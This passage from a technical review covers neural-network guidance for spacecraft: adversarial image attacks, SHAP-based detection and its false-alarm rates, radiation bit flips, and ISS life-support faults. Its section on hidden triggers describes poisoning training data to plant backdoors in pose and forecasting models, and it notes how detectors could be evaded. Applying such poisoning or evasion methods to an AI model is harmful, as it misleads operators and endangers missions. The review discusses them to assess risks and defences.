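| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Long attacks and late ones did the most harm, since they left less room to recover. But attacks at a strength of 0.1 caused only 2 misses in 24 combinations, compared with 10 at the weaker strength of 0.05. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the stronger attacks caused fewer misses. If each combination was run only once, chance may account for some of the difference. The direction of a pose error can also matter as much as its size.

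The guidance rule also makes the system look more fragile than a real one. It calculates the camera's next position directly from the estimated position, so a bad estimate takes effect at once. A real spacecraft has inertia, and its navigation filter would absorb part of a brief error.

### Detecting an attack from the network's explanations

City's detector uses SHAP values, which divide a network's output among the features that produced it. They derive from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players who contributed different amounts. If f(x) is the output for an image and f̄ the average output for a set of reference images, then

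f(x) − f̄ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φⱼ is the contribution of feature j. Calculating this for a million colour values would take too long, so Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 internal features just before the output. The pose network has nine output numbers, which gives 9,000 contributions per image. A second network learned to distinguish the patterns from 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked images. An attacked image may produce a plausible pose but reach it through an unusual combination of features.

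In three simulated approaches with attacks in bursts of five images, the detector classified 99.21 per cent of images correctly. It made no mistakes at an attack strength of 0.5 and was 97 to 99 per cent accurate at 0.01. On photographs of a one-ninth-scale model of the Jason-1 satellite, it was 96.29 per cent accurate overall and 90.44 per cent accurate at 0.01. Simple averages of the published results are slightly higher than the overall figures, at 99.52 per cent for the simulations and 97.78 per cent for the photographs.

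In the simulated rendezvous, the attacks that were hardest for the detector to catch were too weak to cause a miss. The laboratory results are less reassuring because the faintest attacks affected position more than they did in simulation. Orientation error in the photographs stayed below about 1 degree at every attack strength.

The accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences. In the simulated test, an attack had a 20 per cent chance of starting. If that chance applied to each unattacked image, about 56 per cent of all images were attacked. With 0.79 per cent of answers wrong, the false-alarm rate could then be anywhere from zero to 1.8 per cent. The same calculation for the laboratory test, where bursts lasted 10 images, gives a range from zero to 13 per cent.

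### A Mars landing with a tiny camera image

In the project's other scenario, a learned policy landed a simulated spacecraft on Mars using only camera images. Wang and Aouf built the simulator from a terrain model of Jezero Crater and gave the lander a camera image of 24 by 24 pixels (*Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, 2024). ESA reports that three policies ran in sequence, with handovers at 400 and 30 metres, and that all 300 trials without an attack ended in a soft landing.

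The faintest attack changed each colour value by one step out of 255, and the lander still succeeded every time. Stronger attacks could make it land badly, but the detectors recognised them more reliably. The small image may have helped the lander. With only 1,728 colour values, a directed change can have at most about 42 times the effect of random noise, rather than the 1,000 times possible in a much larger image.

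The better of two detectors was 97.89 per cent accurate when an attack lasted until touchdown, but only 92.92 per cent accurate when the attack stopped after 30 time steps. ESA attributes the drop to the attack leaving the lander in states absent from training, where the detector had to distinguish altered images from true images of unfamiliar situations. An alarm could therefore continue after the attack had ended, when the lander needed to rely on its camera again.

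*Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2022) examined such attacks against spacecraft pose estimation two years before Wang and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work. The study came from the UK's FAIR-SPACE Hub, a publicly funded research programme in robotics and AI. It compared three ways of altering images: a repeated version of City's one-step method, a second network trained to produce alterations, and a direct search for the best alteration. The direct search worked best. Khadka and colleagues concluded that defences still needed work.

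City tested its detector only against the one-step method, so the accuracy it measured is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch stronger attacks. The evidence is even weaker for an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for alterations that leave the SHAP values normal.

### From image files to real surfaces

City's digital attacks altered the image after the camera had taken it, and could alter each frame differently. A pattern on the target has to work from many distances and angles. In the camera model from City's laboratory tests, a panel 1 metre wide covers about 11 pixels at 60 metres and 64 pixels at 10 metres. Fine detail that affects the network up close would blur at a distance, and moving shadows would change the pattern's colours.

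City tested one physical version of the attack by projecting a calculated pattern onto the satellite model. The detector's accuracy fell to 80 per cent, which ESA attributes to factors such as lighting and the camera's image processing. The same factors may have weakened the attack. ESA gives no pose error for this test, so it isn't clear whether the pattern misled the pose network.

Tests outside the space field have had mixed results. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patterns placed in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures. But *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) cites work by Du and colleagues on a pattern that withstood changes in the atmosphere and over time. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by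 Nemcovsky and colleagues, in which physical patterns greatly increased the error of a system that estimates a vehicle's motion from camera images. None of these tests involved one spacecraft approaching another.

A navigation filter would reduce the effect of a short attack. In the simplified filter used earlier for DART, with a gain of 0.1, five images with the same false offset move the estimate by 41 per cent of that offset, and 20 images move it by 88 per cent. If the offset appeared suddenly, a gate could reject it entirely.

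Errors that grow slowly are harder to stop. With the same gain, one measurement a second and a gate of 3 metres, the filter would accept measurements that drifted by just under 0.3 metres a second. After a minute, its estimate would be about 15 metres wrong. A fixed pattern on a satellite is unlikely to produce such a steady drift, but someone who controls the image data might.

Someone might interfere with a controller by spoofing a sensor, which means sending it a false signal that it measures as genuine. A false GPS signal could have set off DART's cycle of resets, with no neural network involved.

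### Hidden triggers in training data

Poisoned training data can give a model a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan. The model works normally until a particular pattern appears, then produces the output the attacker intended. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, distinguishes attackers who control the training process from those who can only alter the data. Most of its examples come from simulated tasks, and a few come from robot arms. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines the threat for drones.

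In *6DAttack*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in networks that estimate the poses of everyday objects. They altered 5 to 20 per cent of the training examples so that images containing a second object, such as a toy, were paired with a false pose. In tests, the estimated pose was wrong by more than 5 centimetres and 5 degrees for every image containing the trigger. A similar attack on the SPEED+ benchmark would require altering at least about 3,000 rendered images.

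Guo and colleagues had less control over which wrong pose appeared. DenseFusion, a network that calculates the pose directly, came close to the chosen pose in up to 97.7 per cent of triggered images. PVNet, which like the most accurate spacecraft networks first locates points on the object, came close in only 4 to 38 per cent. The difference matters for a spacecraft because a filter is more likely to reject erratic poses than a consistent false one.

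Ordinary tests would not always reveal the trigger. Poisoning 15 per cent of DenseFusion's training data barely changed its accuracy on clean images. Poisoning the same share of PVNet's data cut its accuracy on one object from 54 to 18 per cent, which an engineer would probably notice, but poisoning 5 per cent left it at 54 per cent. Retraining a poisoned network on clean data moved the false pose away from the one the attacker chose, but did not restore the correct pose.

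The test closest to space operations used telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an ESA competition held in 2025. The organisers used real data from an ESA mission to make 45 poisoned versions of a forecasting model of a type that ESA is considering for operations. They altered only one-thirtieth of the data. When the trigger, a pattern lasting 12.5 hours, appeared in the recent measurements, a poisoned model repeated it in its forecast. Kotowski and colleagues warn that false forecasts could confuse mission controllers or, at worst, send a spacecraft repeatedly into safe mode.

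Contestants had to reconstruct each trigger T. They had the clean model for comparison and knew the trigger's length and the kind of response it caused, which a real investigator might not. Only half of the 217 teams did better than an entry consisting entirely of zeros. The winner's average error was about 4 per cent of the trigger's range. One step of the winning method used the fact that, for a poisoned model f and clean data X,

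f(X + T) − f(X) ≈ T

so feeding the model's response back in as the next guess could bring the guess closer to T. This works only because these models reproduced their triggers. It would not find a toy that causes a false pose.

The competition models did not control anything, but a life-support model that forecasts cabin carbon dioxide could have the same weakness. A falsely reassuring forecast could delay the crew's response by hours. Kotowski and colleagues point out that natural drift or an unusual manoeuvre can resemble poisoning, so an expert still has to judge whether a reconstructed trigger is hostile.

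### False alarms during an approach

An attack detector would spend nearly all its time on images that nobody had altered. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent, within the range consistent with City's simulated results, and it checks one image a second during a 20-minute approach. It would raise

1,200 × 0.005 = 6

false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, only about one approach in 400 would have none. Even if one approach in 1,000 came under attack, operators would see about 6,000 false alarms for every attack.

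One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance that three given successive images would all trigger one would be 0.005³, or one in 8 million, and three false alarms in a row would occur in about one in 6,700 approaches.

But successive images show almost the same scene. If glare on a solar panel triggers one false alarm, it will probably still be there a second later. Suppose the overall rate remains 0.5 per cent but each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The six alarms then arrive in runs that average five images, so there are on average 1.2 runs per approach. The chance that a run reaches three alarms is 0.8², or 64 per cent. That gives about 0.77 false triples per approach, roughly 5,000 times the number expected if false alarms were independent.

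Waiting for more alarms would reduce this number but delay the response. In City's rendezvous, attacks of five images caused a miss in only one of 30 combinations, so a delay of two or three images would have been acceptable. The lander in the earlier example, however, had one second to spare. If every confirmed alarm makes the spacecraft back away, an attacker can also prevent a docking just by setting off the detector.

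### Keys, training data and independent sensors

Authenticated commands carry a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. The spacecraft checks the code and rejects any command or software update that someone has forged or altered on the way. The check can't detect a poisoned model that the mission's own engineers have approved and sent. It also doesn't protect against false light entering the camera or a false signal reaching a radio receiver.

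Engineers therefore have to protect the training data as well. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) classes the data's integrity as a security requirement, not just a quality one. A team can record where each image came from, keep tamper-evident copies, and compare every new model with its predecessor before uploading it. The ESA competition simulated this last check, and its results suggest that comparing models is worthwhile but may miss a subtle trigger.

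Developers can also use an artificial opponent to find weaknesses before launch. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, trained a second agent to disturb a simulated lander within physical limits, then trained the lander and its opponent in turn. Domain randomisation improves a policy's average performance over random disturbances, whereas this method aims for

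max over policies of (min over allowed disturbances of performance)

Preliminary experiments with deliberate interference revealed weaknesses that random disturbances had not exposed. There are only early signs that the lander itself becomes more robust, and the method covers only the disturbances that the designers allow.

Independent sensors can limit the harm from an undetected attack. If the spacecraft accepts the camera's distance only when it is within 2 metres of a lidar's, an attacker who controls the camera image can't shift the accepted distance by much more than that. The limit could not be much tighter with City's network, because its position error averages 0.49 metres even without an attack. City's detector doesn't offer this protection, because it relies on features that the same network extracts from the same image.

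A second sensor also gives the spacecraft something to navigate by after it rejects the camera's data, which neither of City's scenarios provided. For this to work, the lidar's data must reach the guidance software by a separate path. If both sensors send their measurements through one compromised computer, an attacker can alter the measurements so that they agree.

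## Fault injection and radiation tests

Radiation can alter data inside a spacecraft's computer. When a charged particle passes through a silicon chip, it frees electrons along its path. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its stored bit flips, which engineers call a single-event upset. The cell still works afterwards, so writing the correct value back repairs the error. Neutrons have no charge, but a neutron that hits a silicon nucleus can release charged fragments that flip bits in the same way.

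A bit can flip on the first day of a mission, but cumulative damage builds up over months or years as radiation traps charge in a chip's insulating layers and knocks atoms out of place in its crystal. Transistors then leak current, switch at the wrong voltage and may finally stop working, and rewriting the stored data can't repair them.

### One flipped bit in a weight

The harm from a flip depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number f. Its value is

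(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/2²³)

For a network weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In a weight between −2 and 2 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping any one of 17 of the 32 bits changes the value by less than 1 per cent. Only flipping the highest exponent bit, from 0 to 1, makes the value enormous. Most trained weights lie in this range, so most weights in a network have one bit that can cause this error.

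Fixed-point formats limit how much a single bit flip can change a value. In a 16-bit format with eight bits after the binary point, the worst flip turns 0.5 into −127.5. That would still ruin many calculations, but the error is far smaller than in 32-bit floating point, where one flip can turn 0.5 into about 10³⁸.

### Faults injected into drone software

In fault injection, researchers deliberately corrupt a program's data and observe the effect. The closest tests to spacecraft control involve drones. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) describes bit flips in a learned policy that steered a drone from camera images. Flips in the stored image did little harm, because they affected a single frame and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Flips in the weights shortened the drone's safe flight more than temporary flips in the activations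 (the values that pass between layers), because the network reuses each weight many times. A corrupted weight also stays wrong until it is overwritten.

*MAVFI* (2021) reports similar tests on a drone's complete navigation software, with 100 flights for each evaluation. Flips in sign and exponent bits caused more failures, longer flights and higher energy use than flips in other bits, as expected from the arithmetic above.

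Unlike a single flip in a stored number, a fault in a processor's logic can corrupt several bits of a result at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes injecting faults into the logic of a graphics processor over more than three million simulator hours. The corrupted results included zeros, infinities and invalid numbers, and of the results with flipped bits, most had more than one. A network that survives one flipped weight may therefore still fail when the circuit that multiplies the weights is faulty.

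Particle beams produce a more realistic mixture of faults than fault injection does. But according to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), researchers can observe few signals inside the chip during beam tests, so they learn less about how an error spreads.

### Networks in particle beams

Several beam tests have used Zynq UltraScale+ chips, which combine ordinary processors with programmable logic (circuitry that engineers can configure for a particular job). In these tests, the logic sped up a neural network's arithmetic. The networks recognised images and did not control anything.

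*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (Agiakatsikas and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of one of these chips in a neutron beam. The whole campaign delivered as many neutrons as a chip would receive in more than 1.3 million hours at sea level in New York. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier.

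| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 2,964 | 49.5% |
| Numerical error, but the right class | 2,886 | 48.2% |
| Wrong class, with no crash | 46 | 0.8% |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% |

Of the 3,021 runs in which the radiation had a visible effect, 96 per cent still gave the right class. The share of harmless bit flips was probably higher, because some of the correct runs may have included flips that changed nothing. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) illustrates one reason flips can be harmless. A neutron beam caused 492 flips in a weight memory of 262,144 bits, of which the network used only 10,240. If the flips were evenly spread, only about 19 of them hit a bit the network used.

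The ratio of crashes to silent errors varies widely from test to test. Memon and colleagues cite a 2019 neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues in which 75,527 runs produced 25 wrong outputs and only one hang. The tested system had error-correcting main memory and regularly repaired part of its programmable logic. The researchers counted any numerical difference as an error and consecutive wrong outputs as a single error.

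Memon and colleagues tested an unprotected neural-network accelerator with protons at a cyclotron in Poland. The network classified ten small pictures in random order, in blocks of 100 that took 2.34 seconds each. Seven failures stopped the classification. The team recovered from two by restarting the program, from four by rebooting or resetting the board, and from one only by turning off the beam and cycling the power.

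Two other failures were silent. In the longer one, the network classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the set contained no birds. The program kept running and returned an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log and power readings looked normal. A memory test had passed, but it ran before the classifications and covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory. After about 0.9 seconds of wrong answers, a scheduled reload of the accelerator and its weights ended the block. The next block failed to run, so it isn't clear whether the reload had fixed the fault.

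All nine failures occurred with a wide beam that also covered the board's main memory, and none with a narrower beam centred on the processor chip. The memory might be the cause, but the wide-beam runs came last, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

These counts are not flight failure rates, because a beam compresses years of exposure into minutes. To convert them, engineers use the cross-section σ, the number of events divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. For a flux φ, the expected event rate is

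σ × φ

The cross-section (σ) for silent failures under the wide beam was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. If an average of 10 similar protons per square centimetre struck this unprotected board each second, it would fail silently about once every 20 years. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 5 to 160 years, because the estimate rests on only two silent failures. A severe solar storm could expose a craft in deep space to a flux 1,000 times higher, which would shorten the average time between silent failures to about a week.

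### Why silent errors matter most in control

A crash is easy to detect because the program stops sending its regular signal to a watchdog timer, which can then restart the computer or hand over to a backup. A silent wrong output arrives on time and in the right format, so it doesn't trigger the watchdog, and the vehicle acts on it.

Many errors that are harmless in a classifier could matter in a controller. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so small changes to the scores usually don't change its output. A pose network or policy produces numbers that other software uses directly. In such a network, each of the 2,886 numerical errors in the neutron test would have changed an estimate or a command, though perhaps by a trivial amount.

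A persistent fault is worse than an isolated one because feedback can't correct it. A policy stuck on one output, as the classifier was, would give the same command wherever the vehicle went. In the earlier docking example, 0.9 seconds of unwanted thrust would add less than 0.02 metres a second, which a healthy controller could easily remove. For the lander with one second to spare, a fault lasting the same 0.9 seconds would use up almost the entire margin.

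### Hardware that is always slightly wrong

Some proposed hardware would make a small error in every calculation. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, so it can store a weight as a conductance G, the inverse of resistance. In a grid of memristors, each input is a voltage V, and the current from a column is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

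The memristor grid multiplies and adds in one step, which saves energy. Memristors also resist bit flips well, although the circuits around them may still need protection. However, memristors are imprecise because their conductance varies slightly with each reading and drifts over time.

In *Memristor-based neural network accelerators for space applications*, Rudge, Dold and colleagues (2026) simulated a guidance network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons running on memristor hardware. The network chooses the thrust for a transfer between two orbits around the Sun. Reading noise averaged about 1 per cent of the conductance for one type of memristor and 2 per cent for another. The best memristor version had an average error score of 0.010, compared with about 0.003 to 0.005 for digital networks. It could still carry out a transfer in simulation, but with noisier commands.

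Rudge and colleagues reached that score by calculating each layer 64 times and averaging the results. Averaging N readings divides random noise by √N, here eight, but it doesn't reduce drift, which shifts all 64 readings in the same direction.

Most of the improvement over earlier work came from replacing the softplus function, a smooth curve that each neuron applies to its input, with a sine wave. But the sine network was much more fragile. The table gives error scores with 10 per cent of the memristors stuck at random values.

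| Network | No faults | 10% stuck | 10% stuck, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | about 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.086 |
| Sine | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.87 |

Drift also degraded the sine network rapidly from about half a second after programming, which makes it unsuitable for a transfer that lasts months unless the hardware keeps rewriting its weights. Rudge and colleagues link this fragility to the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. They estimated the constant at 198 for the sine network. Stretching the sine wave reduced it to 1 and made the network far more resistant to drift, but initial accuracy fell almost to that of the softplus version, so a comparison of fault-free accuracy alone would favor the original sine network, even though it fails sooner.

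### Error-correcting memory and reloading

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. If flips hit a word at an average rate λ, and the computer rewrites the word with a clean value every T seconds, the chance of two or more flips between rewrites is approximately

(λT)²/2

Halving T therefore makes an uncorrectable error four times less likely in each interval. The rewriting step, called scrubbing, is essential. On the board that Memon and colleagues tested, the processor's on-chip memory corrected the data at one address each time software read it, but left the faulty bit in place. The board's main memory, which held the network's weights, had no error correction.

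Memory protection also leaves the accelerator's logic unprotected. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022), which describes an earlier test on the same chip family, reports that error correction considerably protected the processor's software and that the programmable logic was the most vulnerable part.

Periodic reloading restores corrupted weights from a clean copy, and on a Zynq chip it can also restore the accelerator's configuration. It doesn't repair the operating system, and errors stay active until the next reload. Blocks in the proton test started about 40 seconds apart. A docking craft that reloaded its controller at that interval could pass the 19-second limit for reversing its thrusters before the next reload.

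Memon and colleagues suggest regularly running the network on an input whose correct output is known. At the speed of their accelerator, one such check after every 20 images would take about 5 per cent of the computing time and could expose a stuck output within about half a second. They didn't test the method, and a check could miss a fault that affects only other inputs.

Engineers can also train a network to tolerate bit flips by corrupting its values during training. *BERRY* (2023) reports that this made a drone's learned policy more robust to bit errors caused by running its processor at low voltage. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs damaged weights from intact ones. Training pushes the weights towards a simple shared pattern, so the software can estimate a missing value without a stored copy. If engineers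 accept a 5 per cent rise in error, the method extends the time between reloads by a median factor of 2.04, compared with 1.62 for ordinary error-correcting memory. At a 50 per cent rise, the factors are 1.96 and 1.07. The method could help a spacecraft with cheap commercial memory, but it requires the locations of the corrupt weights.

### Limits on values and voting among copies

A simple limit on internal values prevents the largest errors. If software keeps every weight between −1 and 1, the flip that turned 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ produces 1 instead. This does not catch the sign flip to −0.5, so the final commands also need limits. The check must also reject invalid numbers explicitly. In standard floating-point arithmetic, testing whether an invalid number is above the limit returns false, so the number would pass as safe.

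Voting can correct errors of any size. Three computers run the same network on the same input, and a voter takes the middle of the three outputs. An average would be a poor choice, because a single value of 10³⁸ would dominate it. If each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³

When three computers run the same controller and a voter takes the majority output, at least two must fail for the vote to fail. If each fails independently with probability 0.001, the chance of this is about 3 in a million. The computers need separate memory and processors, and the voter itself needs protection. If all three load their weights from one corrupted file, they will agree on the wrong answer.

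Identical copies of a controller will also agree when the error comes from training, which is a common-cause failure. Three healthy copies of Church and Nikolian's pose system would all make the same large errors, which affected about one laboratory photograph in 730. In this example, the shared errors would be more than 450 times as common as double failures from random faults.

Voting is harder on memristors because even fault-free copies produce slightly different outputs. The voter has to allow for these differences, so it can miss a fault that changes the output by a similarly small amount.

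### The Airbus A320 recall

A recent aviation case that involved no neural network shows how much the effect of corrupted data can depend on software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account republished on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA).

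On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event showed that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) before the aircraft flew again. The trade publication ch-aviation reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the change.

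The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious than many accounts of the recall. Its *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued in July, calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. In *Single Event Upset*, the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC considers a particle strike the most likely trigger. Airbus's statement establishes that radiation could corrupt the data, but not that it did so on this flight.

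EASA banned ELAC version L104 from the affected aircraft and accepted version L103+ in its place. According to ch-aviation, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update on newer aircraft, while older ones needed new hardware. If Airbus's analysis is correct, the update had made some aircraft more vulnerable to the same radiation. Engineers who retrain a network or change the software around it would therefore need to repeat their fault tests, even if the processor stays the same.

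Those tests should include switchovers from one computer to another. According to BEA's notice, the A320's pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between ELACs.

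## Operating records and test data from life-support systems

Most faults in life-support equipment develop over weeks or years, as filters clog, metal corrodes and sensors lose their calibration. Engineers have documented such faults on the International Space Station for more than two decades. No learned controller is known to have run a spacecraft's life support, so these records describe conventional control of ageing equipment. Researchers have tested trained models on laboratory rigs and past telemetry, mostly to detect or diagnose faults.

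### How the station controls its air and water

Much of the station's life-support equipment has its own controller, which follows fixed rules. *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that maintains oxygen. A mass spectrometer called the Major Constituent Analyzer calculates the partial pressure of oxygen from the mix of gases in an air sample and the total cabin pressure. A computer receives the result and can command a valve assembly to add oxygen. The oxygen generator, which splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, has a separate controller that shuts it down if a sensor detects hydrogen in the oxygen.

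The equipment is closely linked, although its controllers are separate. The urine processor sends distilled water to the water processor, which also takes in condensation from cabin air and supplies water to the oxygen generator. A toilet blockage can therefore disrupt water recovery and, if it lasts, the oxygen supply.

According to Jones, NASA expected to manage these links with a supervisory controller until design work in the early 1990s showed this was not feasible. NASA then expected to add one later. A 2004 specification for the water recovery system still required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

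In orbit, failure rates were high, repairs were difficult and even normal operation took considerable human effort, so NASA then put less work into system-level automation and more into making each subsystem reliable and easy to maintain. This was reasonable, because a supervisory controller can change the set points of working machines but can't free a stuck valve. Jones adds that there has been only one operational system of this kind, whereas carmakers have refined automatic control over many generations of vehicles.

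Automation can work in life support. In one NASA ground test, planning software ran a water recovery system around the clock for 16 months, though it did not use a trained policy. Jones describes a series of reinforcement learning simulations by Nakane and colleagues in which the learned controllers could respond to a malfunctioning subsystem, but only after a delay, and needed advance training for emergencies.

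NASA is still gathering ideas for AI-driven anomaly response. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* reports that companies had until 18 February 2026 to describe systems that could detect anomalies, infer their causes, predict how soon they would take effect and present these findings to a crew working under time pressure.

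### Three faults from first signal to repair

Boeing and NASA engineers regularly publish accounts of life-support problems on the International Space Station. *International Space Station (ISS) Environmental Control and Life Support (ECLS) System Overview* (Balistreri, Van Keuren and colleagues, 2024) covers 2023 and some earlier events.

In the Node 3 module, a heat exchanger chills cabin air until moisture condenses, and a separator collects the water. A sensor downstream began to detect liquid water more often, which usually means that the heat exchanger has degraded. The crew replaced the exchanger, but the frequent detections continued. The engineers then investigated the separator, where the water pressure had been rising slowly. They had first attributed that rise to a shift in the pressure sensor.

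The crew replaced the separator too, and the wet readings stopped about six days later. The cause was still unclear, because someone had also raised the module's temperature setting. A test with water droplets showed that the original heat exchanger could still remove humidity effectively, so the engineers decided to reuse it in the airlock. A maintenance log of this episode would be a poor source of training labels, because it would list two replacements but no confirmed cause, and at least one of the replaced parts still worked.

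The carbon dioxide removal unit in the US laboratory module failed more abruptly. A valve stalled halfway during a changeover between beds and left the blower connected to an evacuated bed for several minutes. Without enough air, the blower failed, probably because its air bearings were damaged. The crew replaced the valve and installed a used blower from another carbon dioxide removal system on the station, but that blower wouldn't start.

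The likely cause was a mistake in an old ground test that sent an abnormally high current through the blower. Engineers think this damaged its Hall effect sensors, which detect the position of a motor's rotor. The new motor controller needed those sensors, and a second, unused blower restored the unit. The previous controller hadn't used the sensors, so months of normal operation in the old location gave no sign of the fault. Data from those months would have given a model trained on them no basis for rejecting the blower.

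The oxygen generator's trouble lasted longest. From early 2020, the generator shut down several times after entering standby because the pressure in its water loop fell below a limit. Flight controllers first shortened the standby periods from five minutes to one. In 2021, engineers lowered the shutdown limits within the hazard controls and flight rules. They could examine the suspect pressure regulator only after it returned to Earth in January 2022. When they took it apart that April, they found corrosion between two closely fitting parts and traced it to poor surface treatment of the metal.

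Spares can also fail in storage. In March 2021, the crew tried two new pumps for the oxygen generator, and neither would turn. Both had been stored full of water for about ten years, and deposits from their corroding fittings had jammed the gears. This common-cause failure forced the crew to reinstall the old pump. The engineers concluded that the best way to keep a spare usable was to run it in the generator.

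### A carbon dioxide sensor that drifts low

In the separator case, engineers suspected the sensor, but the equipment may have been at fault. The opposite mistake is to trust a sensor that has drifted. This can be harder to notice because the controller adjusts the system to keep the sensor's reading normal.

Suppose a controller adjusts a fan to hold a carbon dioxide reading at a target r. Let c be the true level, q the flow through the sorbent, η the sorbent's efficiency and G the rate at which the crew produce the gas. When production and removal balance,

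G = η·q·c

If the sensor reads low by b, its reading is c − b. The controller changes the flow until the reading equals r, which gives

c = r + b and q = G / (η·(r + b))

The true level therefore rises by as much as the sensor reading drifts down, while the flow decreases. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives a typical range on the station of 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg and a NASA limit of 3 mmHg averaged over an hour. If the target is 2.5 mmHg and the sensor drifts low by 0.1 mmHg a month, the true level reaches the limit after five months, while the display still reads 2.5 mmHg.

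A worn sorbent instead increases the flow, because the fan must move more air to remove the same amount of gas. The table gives the sorbent's efficiency and the flow as percentages of their original values. Efficiency falls to 83 per cent by month 5 and 71 per cent by month 10.

| Month | Display, mmHg | True level if the sensor drifts, mmHg | Flow, sensor drift only | Flow, worn sorbent only | Flow, both |
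|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 83% | 120% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 71% | 140% | 100% |

With both faults, neither the display nor the flow changes, because the two effects cancel exactly at these rates of wear. An exact match would be a coincidence in practice, but even a partial match would weaken and delay the signal.

Suppose engineers trained a model in month 0 to predict the flow that six people need, so that a mismatch with the measured flow would warn of a fault. If only the sensor drifts, the measured flow is 17 per cent below the prediction by month 5. But it would fall by the same amount if one of the six people left. If the sorbent also wears out, the measured flow matches the prediction and there is no warning. This is model drift, because a reading of 2.5 mmHg no longer corresponds to the same actual pressure as it did in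 training, although the model's weights have not changed.

Regular retraining could remove the only available warning, because a model retrained on data recorded after the sensor drifted would learn to treat the reduced flow as normal.

An independent sensor supplies the missing information. If it measures c correctly, the difference between the two readings gives b, and the balance equation gives the efficiency:

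η = G / (q·c)

In month 5, with both faults present, the second sensor would read 3.0 mmHg. From that, engineers could calculate an error of 0.5 mmHg in the first sensor and a loss of 17 per cent in the sorbent. They would need a good estimate of G, preferably averaged over several days, because people produce more carbon dioxide when they exercise. They would also have to keep the two readings separate, because a controller that averaged them would halve the error in the cabin without revealing it.

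When two sensors disagree, it can be unclear which is wrong, and similar sensors can drift together. Balistreri and colleagues describe a trial of four commercial hydrogen sensors on the oxygen generator. One failed outright in July 2022, and the other three drifted slightly upward during that year. Engineers found the drift by exposing the sensors to a calibration gas every 90 days; comparing the three with one another could have missed much of it. The generator's regular hydrogen sensor needs more upkeep because it must return to Earth for recalibration after 201 days of use.

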